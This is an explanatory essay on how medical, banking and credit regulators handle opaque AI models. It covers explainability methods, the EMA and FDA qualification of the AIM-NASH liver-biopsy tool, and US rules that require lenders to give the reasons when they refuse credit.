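# Whether regulators can approve AI decisions they cannot explain

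## What approval, explanation and validation mean

Many of the AI models that read medical scans, score loan applicants or steer vehicles are opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how they get from input to output, even with full access to the model. This is because a developer chooses only a general mathematical form, and a computer then adjusts its internal numbers (the parameters) until the outputs fit a large set of past cases. Nobody writes down the rules the model applies. The resulting formula can be very accurate even if no one, including the developer, can restate it as reasons.

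Regulators in medicine, banking, consumer credit, aviation and road safety still have to decide what to do with these models. People disagree about whether regulators can approve them partly because they use "approve", "explain" and "validate" to mean different things.

### Three acts called approval

The most familiar form of approval is authorising a product before anyone may sell it. The FDA, the US agency responsible for medicines and medical devices, describes its practice in a consumer guide, *Is It Really 'FDA Approved'?* Makers of the riskiest devices, such as mechanical heart valves, generally have to show a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended uses. Makers of moderate-risk devices can generally seek 510(k) clearance, a lighter route that requires them to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.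 Cleared devices are not technically approved, though people often call them that.

Some AI tools already have regulatory approval. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples, Paige Prostate and Ibex Galen, which look for cancer in images of tissue. Regulators approve such a product for a stated purpose. The FDA does not approve doctors or laboratories, so its approval of a tool does not establish how well a particular hospital will use it.

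When a bank builds a model for its own use, the supervisor accepts or refuses the bank's use of the model, because there is no product to authorise. The clearest case concerns the capital that banks must hold against losses. *IRB approach*, a chapter of the international capital rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), lets banks use their own estimates of credit risk if they have supervisory approval. Another BIS chapter refers to the supervisor's "explicit approval".

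Most bank models do not go through such formal approval. The bank approves them itself, and the supervisor reviews the bank's model risk management, meaning its procedures for building, checking, approving and monitoring models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, describes such procedures, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards and does not cover generative AI, which produces text or images, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own.

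The third act concerns one decision about one person. A US lender that turns an applicant down must send an adverse action notice stating the specific reasons. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, issues the official commentary on Regulation B, the rule behind the notice. The commentary requires the principal reasons but does not fix their number. The lender cannot just say that the applicant missed the qualifying score, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the relevant passage, under which a lender can write "length of residence" and need not write "too short a period of residence". No one licenses the model in this process. The lender has to be able to justify the refusal to the applicant, which may be hard even if its model has passed every test.

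### Why a model can be opaque

Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016, and *Data over dialogue* (2025), a study of medical AI, restates them. The first is intentional concealment, where a company keeps its code or data to itself. The second is technical illiteracy, where the information is available but the reader lacks the training to use it. The third is a mismatch between mathematics in very many dimensions and the scale at which people reason.

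An AI system can be opaque to a regulator because the developer conceals how it works, because the regulator lacks expertise, or because the system is too large to examine. Disclosing every parameter and training record would end the concealment, and the regulator could hire specialists, though that takes longer. Neither step would solve the problem of scale. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people who could in principle understand how a machine functions may fail in practice because it has too many connections and weights to examine. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical paper on scientific computing, makes a similar distinction between restricted access, which is one source of opacity, and complexity, which affects all users equally.

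GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, a body at the BIS that supports financial supervisors. Someone reading one parameter per second without stopping would need about 5,500 years to finish, and would probably still not know why the model wrote a given sentence. The paper also notes that a language model's future behaviour remains hard to assess even when its developer has published its parameters.

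The distinction matters in practice because a firm can claim that opacity it could fix is unavoidable. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, warn against taking claims of technical opacity at face value. They argue that the firm chose how opaque its algorithm would be when it chose the algorithm. Firms can often easily disclose useful facts about even a very complex model, such as what data went into it and how its error rates differ across groups. In a UK survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the financial firms that responded said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from outside suppliers. Some of that must be due to secrecy. The Federal Reserve notes that vendors may withhold code, data or methodology from the banks that buy their models. A contract can require vendors to disclose this information, but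 disclosure wouldn't make a model with 175 billion parameters understandable.

### Explaining a model

Sources disagree on what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain to a human why a model produced its output, and interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand how the model works internally. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards body is now revising, reverses the terms, linking explainability with "how" and interpretability with "why" and with what an output means to its user.

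The swap is not exact. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for NIST, gives the example of a car's "check engine" light coming on. In Broniatowski's sense, the explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. But the irregular fuel flow also answers the question of why the light came on, so Pérez-Cruz and colleagues could call it an explanation too. The two sides disagree less about mechanism than about whether the practical meaning of an output needs its own term.

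There is no majority usage to follow either. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some researchers separate the two terms and others use them interchangeably. The Financial Stability Institute's usage is more practical for regulators because it separates the form of a model from what one can tell a given audience about its output. It also treats explainability as a matter of degree, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to accept the answer "yes, to a certain extent".

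An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches an output. One example is a short decision tree, which is a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. Another is a generalised additive model, which looks up a separate score for each input and adds the scores together. For an opaque model, the usual recourse is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards without simplifying the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that every interpretable model is explainable, but not every explainable model is interpretable.

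Explanations also differ in how much of the model's behaviour they cover. A local explanation accounts for one output, while a global one accounts for the model's behaviour across all its cases. Innani and colleagues treat this distinction as independent of the previous one. In a decision tree, for example, the branch one applicant followed is a local explanation and the whole tree is a global one, and neither requires a post-hoc method.

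Four kinds of post-hoc explanation come up constantly in regulatory debate:

- SHAP divides one output among the inputs, giving each a share of the credit by a rule from game theory for splitting a total among contributors.
- With LIME, an analyst slightly alters the inputs of one case many times over, reruns the opaque model on the altered copies, and fits a simple model to the results.
- A saliency map is a picture marking the parts of an image that, according to the method, drove the output.
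- A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision, for instance a higher income that would have turned a refused loan into an offer.

The first three are feature attributions or close relatives, because they assign credit to parts of the input. With all four, the explanation may not match what the model actually did. Researchers call that match faithfulness, and Innani and colleagues distinguish it from plausibility, with which it is easily confused. One can test faithfulness by covering the highlighted patch of tissue to see whether the model's prediction changes, and plausibility by asking a pathologist whether the patch makes medical sense. A map that highlights the edge of the slide may be faithful, in which case it has exposed a bad model. Pathologists may also find a map convincing because it highlights the tumour, even though it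 misdescribes what the model did.

### Validation

Validation means testing whether a model performs as claimed, on cases it was not built from and for a stated use. The international quality standard that NIST quotes also requires objective evidence tied to "a specific intended use or application". Machine-learning engineers, however, use "validation set" for data they consult while still tuning a model, which is nearly the opposite of what a regulator means. Innani and colleagues cite a recent multidisciplinary consensus, convened by a pathology innovation group, which found that the word's meaning differs substantially among fields such as machine learning, laboratory practice and regulation, and that this affects efforts to bring tools into clinics.

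The Federal Reserve's guidance defines validation to include reviewing a model's design, assumptions and data, as well as comparing its outputs with what later happened. Validation generally comes before first use, though the guidance allows urgent exceptions with tighter controls, and monitoring continues afterwards.

A test result shows how a model performs under the conditions of the test. If a lender built and tested its model on applicants from prosperous years, the measured accuracy may not hold in a recession, because the new applicants differ from the old ones. This difference is known as distribution shift. A model that keeps learning from new data will also eventually differ from the one that was validated, unlike a locked model, which stays the same.

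Validation, in the narrow sense of testing, doesn't require an explanation of how a model works. A hospital can establish that a model finds 94 of every 100 tumours without anyone knowing how it finds them. Most of the argument over opaque models is about whether such testing is enough, and for whom.

### One refused loan, three audiences

Broniatowski's advice to designers is to ask "explainable or interpretable for whom?" An invented case shows how much turns on it.

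A woman asks a bank for an $18,000 loan to replace a delivery van. The bank's model adds together the results of 900 decision trees. Anyone could follow one of the trees, but not all 900 together. The model puts her chance of default at 11%, and the bank turns her down because its limit is 9%.

A bank regulator needs a global explanation that covers which inputs weigh most across all applications, whether errors fall more heavily on some groups, and how the model performed on loans from years outside its training data. It also needs the documents that let its own specialists check the answers. An explanation of one applicant's case is of little use to the regulator, because even a perfect one would reveal almost nothing about the bank's other applicants.

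The loan officer, the professional user here, has to decide whether to let this refusal stand. A SHAP breakdown might start from the average applicant's 5% risk, add 4 points for this applicant's high card balances and 3 for her short time at her address, and subtract 1 for her income, giving 11%. The officer can check that list against the file, which might show that she has lived in the same building for fourteen years and only changed flats four months ago. The sensible next step is to correct the entry and run the model again, because just subtracting the 3 points assumes that nothing else in the model depends on her time at the address.

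The applicant needs a short explanation that she can act on. The CFPB's sample notice is little more than a checklist, with boxes such as "Credit application incomplete". Hers might give card balances and length of residence. It would be more useful to give her a counterfactual, such as that the bank would have said yes if she had owed $3,000 less on her cards. In *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), the law firm Debevoise discusses a similar mortgage refusal and says that knowing the main reasons lets the applicant check the facts, decide whether to appeal, and do better next time. The firm points out that US credit law does not entitle her to a full account of how the model works, and that a human loan officer could not fully account for her own judgment either. That seems right, but the applicant gets those benefits only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that the stated reasons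 are the ones that produced the refusal.

Whether information is safe to disclose also depends on who receives it. Cofone and Strandburg observe that the same details can help the public hold a lender to account and help an applicant game the system. They suggest giving some information to oversight bodies instead of publishing it.

### Five answers

Regulators and scholars have proposed five broad answers to the question of what should be enough to approve an opaque model.

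1. The regulator approves the model on test results, once they show that it performs well enough for its stated use.
2. Whoever uses the model must give each person affected the specific reasons for the decision.
3. For decisions with serious consequences, only interpretable models are allowed.
4. The regulator accepts an opaque model on conditions, such as limits on its use, closer monitoring and human oversight, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose for banks.
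5. The developer must produce evidence from the design process, showing how it specified, built and checked the system at each stage.

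## Approval on test results, as medical regulators practise it

The simplest of the five answers is to approve an opaque model on its test results, usually after comparing it with whatever people use now. Medical regulators in the US and Europe come closest to doing this, and doctors and philosophers of medicine have made the fullest case for it.

### The case for going by results

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before researchers worked out how it acts. They have prescribed lithium to steady patients' moods for more than fifty years, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that they worked justified the use of both drugs. Defenders of approval on results argue that a model that finds tumours should not have to meet a higher standard.

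They add that explanations in medicine have a poor record. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, an extensive operation, on the theory that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were getting more cancer and dying more often. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually have a theory of why they should work.

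Human experts can't fully explain their decisions either. A doctor treating a 79-year-old with diabetes and failing kidneys often has to judge how a drug will act in someone very unlike the people in the trials. She draws on associations built up over years of practice, cannot list them all, and may disagree with an equally qualified colleague. She can give reasons, but people can usually find several plausible reasons for a decision after making it, and none of them has to be the actual cause. A model is easier to test, because a regulator can have it judge 10,000 cases and count the mistakes.

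The argument for approval on test results doesn't apply everywhere. Engineers understand the causes well enough to calculate a bridge's loads and explain why it will hold, and building it without that explanation would be reckless. Defenders of approval on results say medicine is rarely in this position, and they think careful testing should count for more than a theory where people don't understand the causes.

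A weak explanation may also reassure people without protecting them. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that, for decisions about individual patients, current explanation methods are unlikely to help doctors trust AI, see how it decides or reduce its biases. They recommend thorough validation as a more direct way to achieve these goals. In a talk summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, however, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit and monitor AI systems.

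HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports an argument by Boris Babic, I. Glenn Cohen and colleagues that a post-hoc explanation only approximates the opaque model, which still makes the decisions. A doctor who studies the explanation may therefore end up with what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding".

If a regulator insists on a simpler model that is less accurate, more patients will be misdiagnosed. Suppose that 100,000 women attend breast screening and 600 of them have cancer. An opaque model that finds 94% of cancers would find 564, and an interpretable one that finds 90% would find 540, so choosing the interpretable model would give 24 more women a false all-clear. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, note that some authors call a preference for interpretable models a "lethal prejudice". The example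 assumes that the simpler model is less accurate, which is often disputed.

Under the medical version of the argument, a developer could not sell a model on the strength of one good accuracy figure. The regulator should restrict the model to the exact task on which it passed its tests. Developers should test it on data from several places, look for the conditions under which it fails, and compare it with ordinary care in trials that follow new patients. Hospitals should then keep auditing it.

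Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, extend the argument to finance and criminal justice. They classify AI systems by validity (reliability and consistency) and explainability. They would allow valid but opaque systems in high-stakes work, with independent testing before and after release, human fallbacks, and liability for harm. They would restrict explainable systems that haven't yet been validated to supervised trials, and they say systems that are neither valid nor explainable may need an outright ban. They also warn against using validation as an excuse for opacity, and would require developers to invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant.

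The scheme is useful, but it makes validity look more fixed than it is. A model can be valid for one hospital's scanner but not another's, and it may no longer be valid in three years. For the same reason, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel's claim that validation "inherently ensures safety" is too strong. They acknowledge part of the problem when they call for research into how far anyone can assess validity in systems that change.

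### How good the comparison with medicines is

The comparison with aspirin and lithium leaves out how regulators test drugs today. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to the drug at random, so a large difference between the groups afterwards is probably due to the drug. They also count deaths from any cause, which is how the beta-carotene trial revealed a harm that its organisers did not expect. Many tests of medical AI are weaker. The developer runs the model on stored cases and measures how often it matches a reference answer. Such a test doesn't show that patients do better, and it can miss a fault that the stored cases share.

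Defenders can reply that they already asked for trials on new patients, and that the right test depends on the claim. A drug is supposed to change what happens to a patient, so testing it requires comparing patients who took it with patients who didn't. If a model only grades slides, its maker is mostly claiming that it agrees with good graders.

Medicines are also more stable than AI models. A tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, and human bodies respond to it in much the same way from one decade to the next. An image model may get worse overnight when the hospital buys a new scanner. This is a difference of degree, because bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics and doctors give drugs to patients whom the trials excluded. Retesting a model on 1,000 new images also costs far less than repeating a drug trial. Still, input and output conditions matter so much for models that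 the comparison with medicines supports approval only for stated conditions, with continued checking.

The comparison with human experts is also incomplete, because a patient can ask a doctor a follow-up question, and a doctor can notice that a case is odd or lose her licence for carelessness. In reply to the charge of lethal prejudice, Hatherley and colleagues also argue that the benefits of medical AI depend on how doctors and patients interpret its outputs, so a preference for accurate but opaque systems could itself harm patients.

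Other writers dispute the claim that weak explanations are useless. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, concedes that these explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argues that they can still make doctors working with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) also answers the critics. Experiments can test whether doctors catch more errors with explanations.

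### AIM-NASH, a tool that passed on agreement figures

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, has published an unusually detailed record of approving an AI tool based on test results. The tool, AIM-NASH, grades liver biopsies in drug trials for MASH (formerly NASH), a disease not caused by heavy drinking in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring.

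Pathologists grade four features of a liver biopsy: fat (0 to 3), inflammation (0 to 3), ballooning, or swollen and damaged liver cells (0 to 2), and fibrosis, or scarring (0 to 4). The grades help determine who may enter a trial and whether the drug has worked. Even specialist pathologists often disagree about the grades.

EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) accepts the tool as an aid to a single pathologist in such trials. EMA explains that qualification means its medicines committee can accept evidence from the tool as scientifically valid when a company later applies to sell a drug. Qualification does not authorise a product for sale or settle whether the tool complies with EU device law or the AI Act.

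AIM-NASH works in two stages. Neural networks first label each point of a scanned slide as fat, inflammation, ballooning, scarring or something else. Other networks then turn the pattern of labels into the four grades. PathAI, the Boston company that makes the tool, trained the first stage on more than 100,000 annotations by pathologists and the second on grades from ten specialists. During training, the second stage estimated each specialist's bias, such as a tendency to grade high, so that the finished tool could exclude it from its own grades.

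#### What PathAI had to show

PathAI tested the models on two sets of cases that it had not used for training, and then locked the models. EMA notes that the company had written down its pass mark before the second test but not before the first. PathAI then checked that the tool gave the same results on the software platform that trials would use, and that pathologists read scanned slides about as well as glass ones.

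The main measure was weighted kappa, which shows how well two sets of grades agree after allowing for chance. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Here, a two-point difference counts twice as much as a one-point difference. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The reference grades came from panels of two expert pathologists, with a third to settle disagreements. PathAI used kappa to measure AIM-NASH's agreement with the panels and individual pathologists' agreement with the panels. The tool passed if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its kappa minus the pathologists' kappa was above −0.1, which would rule out a shortfall of more than 0.1 at that confidence level.

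PathAI gave two reasons for the margin of 0.1. People commonly interpret kappas in bands of 0.2, such as "moderate" or "strong" agreement, so 0.1 is half a band. Pairs of expert pathologists also differed from one another by roughly that much. EMA accepted this justification. However, a fixed margin is most lenient where the experts are least reliable. For inflammation, individual pathologists reached a kappa of only about 0.3 in the main study, so a tool could have scored up to a third lower and still passed.

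PathAI tested the tool working without a pathologist on 607 samples. It passed on all four features, but only narrowly on fat, where it scored 0.679 against the pathologists' 0.724 and the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference was −0.095. It did clearly better than the pathologists on ballooning, scoring 0.597 against 0.430.

The tool was also much more consistent than pathologists. When technicians scanned the same slides on three different days, it gave the same grade 93% to 96% of the time. With scanners and operators at three different sites, agreement fell to 85% to 91%, and clearly exceeded the 85% target only for ballooning. Pairs of pathologists agreed 45% to 70% of the time, depending on the feature.

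The largest study covered 1,501 cases from three drug trials and tested the tool as trials would use it, with a pathologist reviewing its grades. These are the kappas against the expert panels, as EMA reports them:

| Feature | Pathologist with AIM-NASH | AIM-NASH alone | Individual pathologists without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.674 |
| Inflammation | 0.419 | 0.416 | 0.297 |
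| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.562 | 0.414 |
| Scarring | 0.653 | 0.636 | 0.645 |

The assisted pathologists did clearly better on inflammation and ballooning, the two features on which experts disagree most, and about the same on the other two. Their results on all four features met the margin.

Some of the weaker results matter for drug trials. Few of the samples came from patients with mild disease, and under 1% had no scarring. In PathAI's analysis of how well assisted pathologists separated the two lowest scarring stages from the rest, the result missed the 0.1 margin. Assisted pathologists were also 9.3 percentage points better than unassisted ones at recognising stages 2 and 3, but 8.6 points worse at ruling those stages out. A trial that used assisted pathologists to recruit patients at stages 2 and 3 would therefore find more of them, but would also admit more patients at other stages.

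EMA also pointed out that beating individual pathologists wasn't quite the right test, because in trials AIM-NASH and one pathologist would replace a panel of three. PathAI responded with an extra analysis that compared the tool with a second panel-style consensus. The tool did slightly worse than that consensus but stayed within the margin, which EMA found reassuring.

PathAI also used the tool to regrade biopsies from completed trials. In a trial of the drug pegbelfermin, the difference between drug and placebo was statistically significant with AIM-NASH's grades but not with the original pathologist's. In two trials of semaglutide, some of the drug's apparent effects were smaller with AIM-NASH's grades. EMA saw no sign of systematic bias, since the changes went in both directions, but the pegbelfermin result shows that the choice of grader can affect whether a trial finds a statistically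 significant effect.

#### The overlays and the pathologist

AIM-NASH can colour the slide to show where it found each feature. Unlike the saliency maps they resemble, these overlays show the first stage's labels, which the second stage uses to compute the grades. A pathologist can see from them what the tool found, but not how it got from those findings to a grade of 2 instead of 1.

PathAI tested the overlays separately. Three pathologists judged 160 small image areas for each feature, and the overlays had to mark the feature adequately in clearly more than 85% of the areas that contained it. They met this standard for every feature except ballooning, where the success rate was 87% but the confidence interval extended down to 83%. One pathologist had counted some cells as ballooned that the other two and the tool had not. EMA wrote that "formally, the study cannot be concluded to be successful",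 but accepted the overlays anyway, partly because a pathologist would also read the slide. Pathologists rated the overlays useful or very useful between 35% and 44% of the time, depending on the feature, and were neutral in most other cases.

EMA also relied on the pathologist's presence when it considered what the tool had not been trained on. PathAI had listed several such gaps, including unfamiliar stains and broken-up samples, and EMA thought they mattered less because a pathologist would always be involved.

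The pathologist checks that the sample is usable, looks for signs of other diseases, and then accepts or rejects each grade. If her own grade differs from the tool's by one point, she is expected to accept the tool's. The slide goes to a second pathologist only if the grades differ by two points. If the two pathologists can't agree, the first one's grade stands. Ballooning has only three grades, so she can reject the tool's grade as wrong only if one grade is 0 and the other is 2.

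In the main study, pathologists differed from the tool by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in fewer than 2%. So in 1,000 slides, the tool's grade for a given feature would stand despite a pathologist's disagreement about 150 to 220 times, and a second pathologist would review no more than about 18 slides. This is why the first two columns of the table are almost identical. The rule is sensibly meant to stop individual pathologists from bringing back the inconsistency that the tool is supposed to remove. But it makes human review a much weaker safeguard for the grades than the phrase "accept or reject" suggests. The review may do more to catch bad samples and other diseases, which the kappas don't measure.

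#### What happens after approval

The qualification covers only the locked version of the tool, used with one scanner model. A major change may require a new qualification, and drug companies that rely on the tool must document even minor changes when they apply to sell a drug. EMA worried that small changes could add up. It also noted that PathAI's procedures did not seem to address the gradual loss of accuracy that machine-learning models can suffer as their data change, and said nobody had yet solved this problem satisfactorily. For now, companies must report in each drug application how the tool is performing.

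The opinion does not require anyone to explain why the tool gave a particular grade. In December 2025 the FDA (2025) also qualified AIM-NASH, its first AI tool for drug development. Its reason was similar: pathologists using the tool agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. It also described pathologists as fully responsible for the final interpretation, but EMA's version of the workflow rarely lets them overrule a grade, which gives them little control relative to that responsibility.

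### A test without a doctor

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, and indicates whether the clinic should refer the patient to a specialist. No doctor has to check its result. The FDA authorised it in 2018, after a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites.

The trial was stricter than a test on stored images, though it was not randomised. Staff at ordinary clinics took the photographs, and an independent reading centre graded the patients' eyes using more extensive imaging. The developers had decided in advance that the system must exceed 85% sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, and 82.5% specificity, the share of other patients it correctly clears. It achieved about 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

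This study comes closer to what defenders of approval on results ask for, because it tested the system with the people who would use it. It measured agreement with a reference diagnosis but did not follow patients to see whether fewer of them went blind. That seems acceptable for a screening tool, because doctors already know that treating the disease early saves sight.

### When a doctor can check the basis

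US law does give explanation a role in deciding which medical software the FDA regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January, sets out the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
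2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails the fourth condition is still legal, but it counts as a device, so the FDA can regulate it and may require clearance or approval before sale. For some lower-risk software, the agency chooses not to enforce the device rules. The arrangement makes sense if one thinks of the FDA's review as a substitute for the doctor's. The FDA may have to check the product only if the doctor can't check the advice herself.

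Software that analyses scans, biopsies, heart traces or continuous glucose readings fails the first condition, so it can't qualify for this exemption however well it explains its findings. A program that reads the radiologist's written report instead of the scan may qualify.

The FDA suggests that developers explain the basis of a recommendation by stating the software's purpose and inputs, describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, describing the data, and reporting the results of clinical studies. The output should also point out anything unusual about the patient's information, such as missing values. Much of this is evidence about performance, but the agency also says it helps doctors to see how the software applied its logic to the particular patient. One of its examples is a program that shows how a kidney patient's details match the criteria in treatment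 guidelines.

The developer of an opaque model could supply most of that information but would struggle with the last part. The guidance doesn't rule such models out, since it mentions AI methods as a possible approach and applies the same standard to complex and proprietary software. It also allows developers to meet the condition in other ways. But a doctor couldn't learn from a description of the training data and test results why the model ranked one drug above another for her patient.

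The FDA doesn't think software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth condition, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar factors may be exempt from device regulation, but the same software would not be exempt if it predicted an event within 24 hours.

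In January 2025, the FDA published separate draft guidance on what makers of AI medical devices should submit. The recommended submission includes a description of the model, information about the data, test results for different groups of patients, and plans for monitoring the device after release.

### Where European regulators ask for explanations

EMA's general policy on opaque models is stricter than its opinion on AIM-NASH might suggest. In a reflection paper on AI that it adopted in 2024, the agency says it prefers transparent models. It may accept an opaque one if the developer shows that transparent models don't perform well enough or aren't robust enough, and it encourages developers to supply explanations from methods such as SHAP and LIME. The AIM-NASH opinion cites the paper, but only on how models lose accuracy over time.

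Rules for drug factories may go further. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft of Annex 22, which would add rules on AI to the EU's standards for manufacturing medicines. For critical uses, the draft allows only models that stay fixed and always give the same output for the same input, and says a model should do at least as well as the process it replaces. During testing, the manufacturer should record which features led to each decision, using feature attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME or heat maps where applicable. Someone should review those features before approving the test results.

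Suppose a camera system that rejects cracked vials passes its accuracy test. A heat map might show that the system was responding to a reflection that happened to appear on most of the cracked test vials, so it would probably fail under different lighting. This is close to the use Ghassemi recommends, because the explanation helps a tester find faults and nobody has to rely on it for an individual decision. The method works only if the heat map accurately shows what the system responded to.

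## Reasons owed to the person in credit and data-protection law

Medical regulators can approve an opaque model by measuring how often it is right, but that measure is of little use to someone a lender has refused. If a credit model classifies 95% of 100,000 applicants correctly, it misclassifies 5,000, and a refused applicant can't tell from the accuracy rate whether she is one of them. To find out, she needs to know why the lender refused her.

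### Why a refused person needs reasons

The woman who was refused a loan for a delivery van can correct the misleading entry about her address only if she learns that it counted against her. If the file is accurate, she may still think the bank shouldn't use that factor, but she can't contest its use without knowing about it. If the file is accurate and the factor is fair, knowing the reason lets her plan, for instance by paying down her cards before she applies again. A more accurate model would reduce the number of people wrongly refused, but it would not help those who still were.

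In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a moral right to explanation on these needs. On the account of rights she uses, a right limits what decision-makers may do, and it must protect an important, widespread and threatened interest better than the alternatives would, without imposing burdens that anyone could reasonably reject. She calls the interest here informed self-advocacy. People need to have a say in the rules that govern them, to adjust their conduct to those rules, and to hold someone to account when the rules are unfair or misapplied.

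One of Vredenburgh's examples is a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to evaluate schoolteachers. The city used its results in deciding whom to fire, and the teachers could find nobody to explain them. She thinks a paper bureaucracy can wrong people in the same way. Her argument applies to institutions that hold power over people and that they can't realistically avoid, including private ones that distribute things everyone needs.

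Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that people need evidence of unfairness, which auditors can collect, more than they need explanations. Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Without a lawyer in the family, most people with the same evidence would probably not have acted on it. Outsiders usually can't tell that a factor shouldn't count until they know the reason for using it.

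Vredenburgh therefore asks for more than a list of factors. Decision-makers should state the rule they applied and the main reasons for having it, which she calls a normative explanation. They should also give a causal explanation of what generally leads to the outcome the rule rewards, such as what helps people repay loans. This explanation describes the world, not how a model processed one file. It also discourages people from gaming the system. Applicants who know only the lender's proxies can learn to fake them, but those who learn what helps people repay can become more likely to repay.

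A short explanation may leave out what the applicant needs, she may not understand a detailed one, and tailoring explanations to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules and giving people free access to experts and advocates, much as welfare claimants have caseworkers.

She points to an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments, which spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$13,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight, including those when they had properly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the general method, people could dispute their debts without knowing how the system had handled their own files.

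That worked because the rule was simple and the mistake was in the rule. In an opaque credit model, the mistake might lie in how forty inputs combine for one unusual applicant, and a high-level summary could easily miss it. Vredenburgh says that technical methods make explanations of algorithms possible and cheap. She is right about the cost, but she also holds that a false explanation is useless or harmful. Her argument therefore depends on these explanations being true, and we can't establish that through philosophy.

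### What a US lender must disclose

The US has required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main law against discrimination in lending, in 1976. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes legislative history that gives examples of useful reasons, such as a short time living in the area, a recent change of job, or too much existing debt. Congress expected the duty to discourage discrimination, since a lender that must explain a refusal can less easily hide a bad motive. It also wanted applicants to be able to correct mistakes and improve their credit.

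A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is "age of automobile". It also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

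That advice fits a traditional scorecard better than a model with 300 inputs. If the four largest factors account for only a third of what pushed the applicant's risk above the limit, a notice that lists them may be accurate but omit most of what led to the decision.

Choosing the reasons isn't straightforward even with a scorecard. The commentary accepts two methods, plus any other that gives substantially similar results. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 80 points and the applicant scores 60:

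| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 12 | 22 | 10 | 24 | 12 |
| Length of residence | 8 | 10 | 2 | 19 | 11 |
| Income | 25 | 28 | 3 | 30 | 5 |
| Age of bank account | 15 | 21 | 6 | 22 | 7 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name card balances and the age of the account under the first method, but card balances and length of residence under the second. Both notices would comply. If the mistake in the applicant's file were about her length of residence, only the second notice would help her find it.

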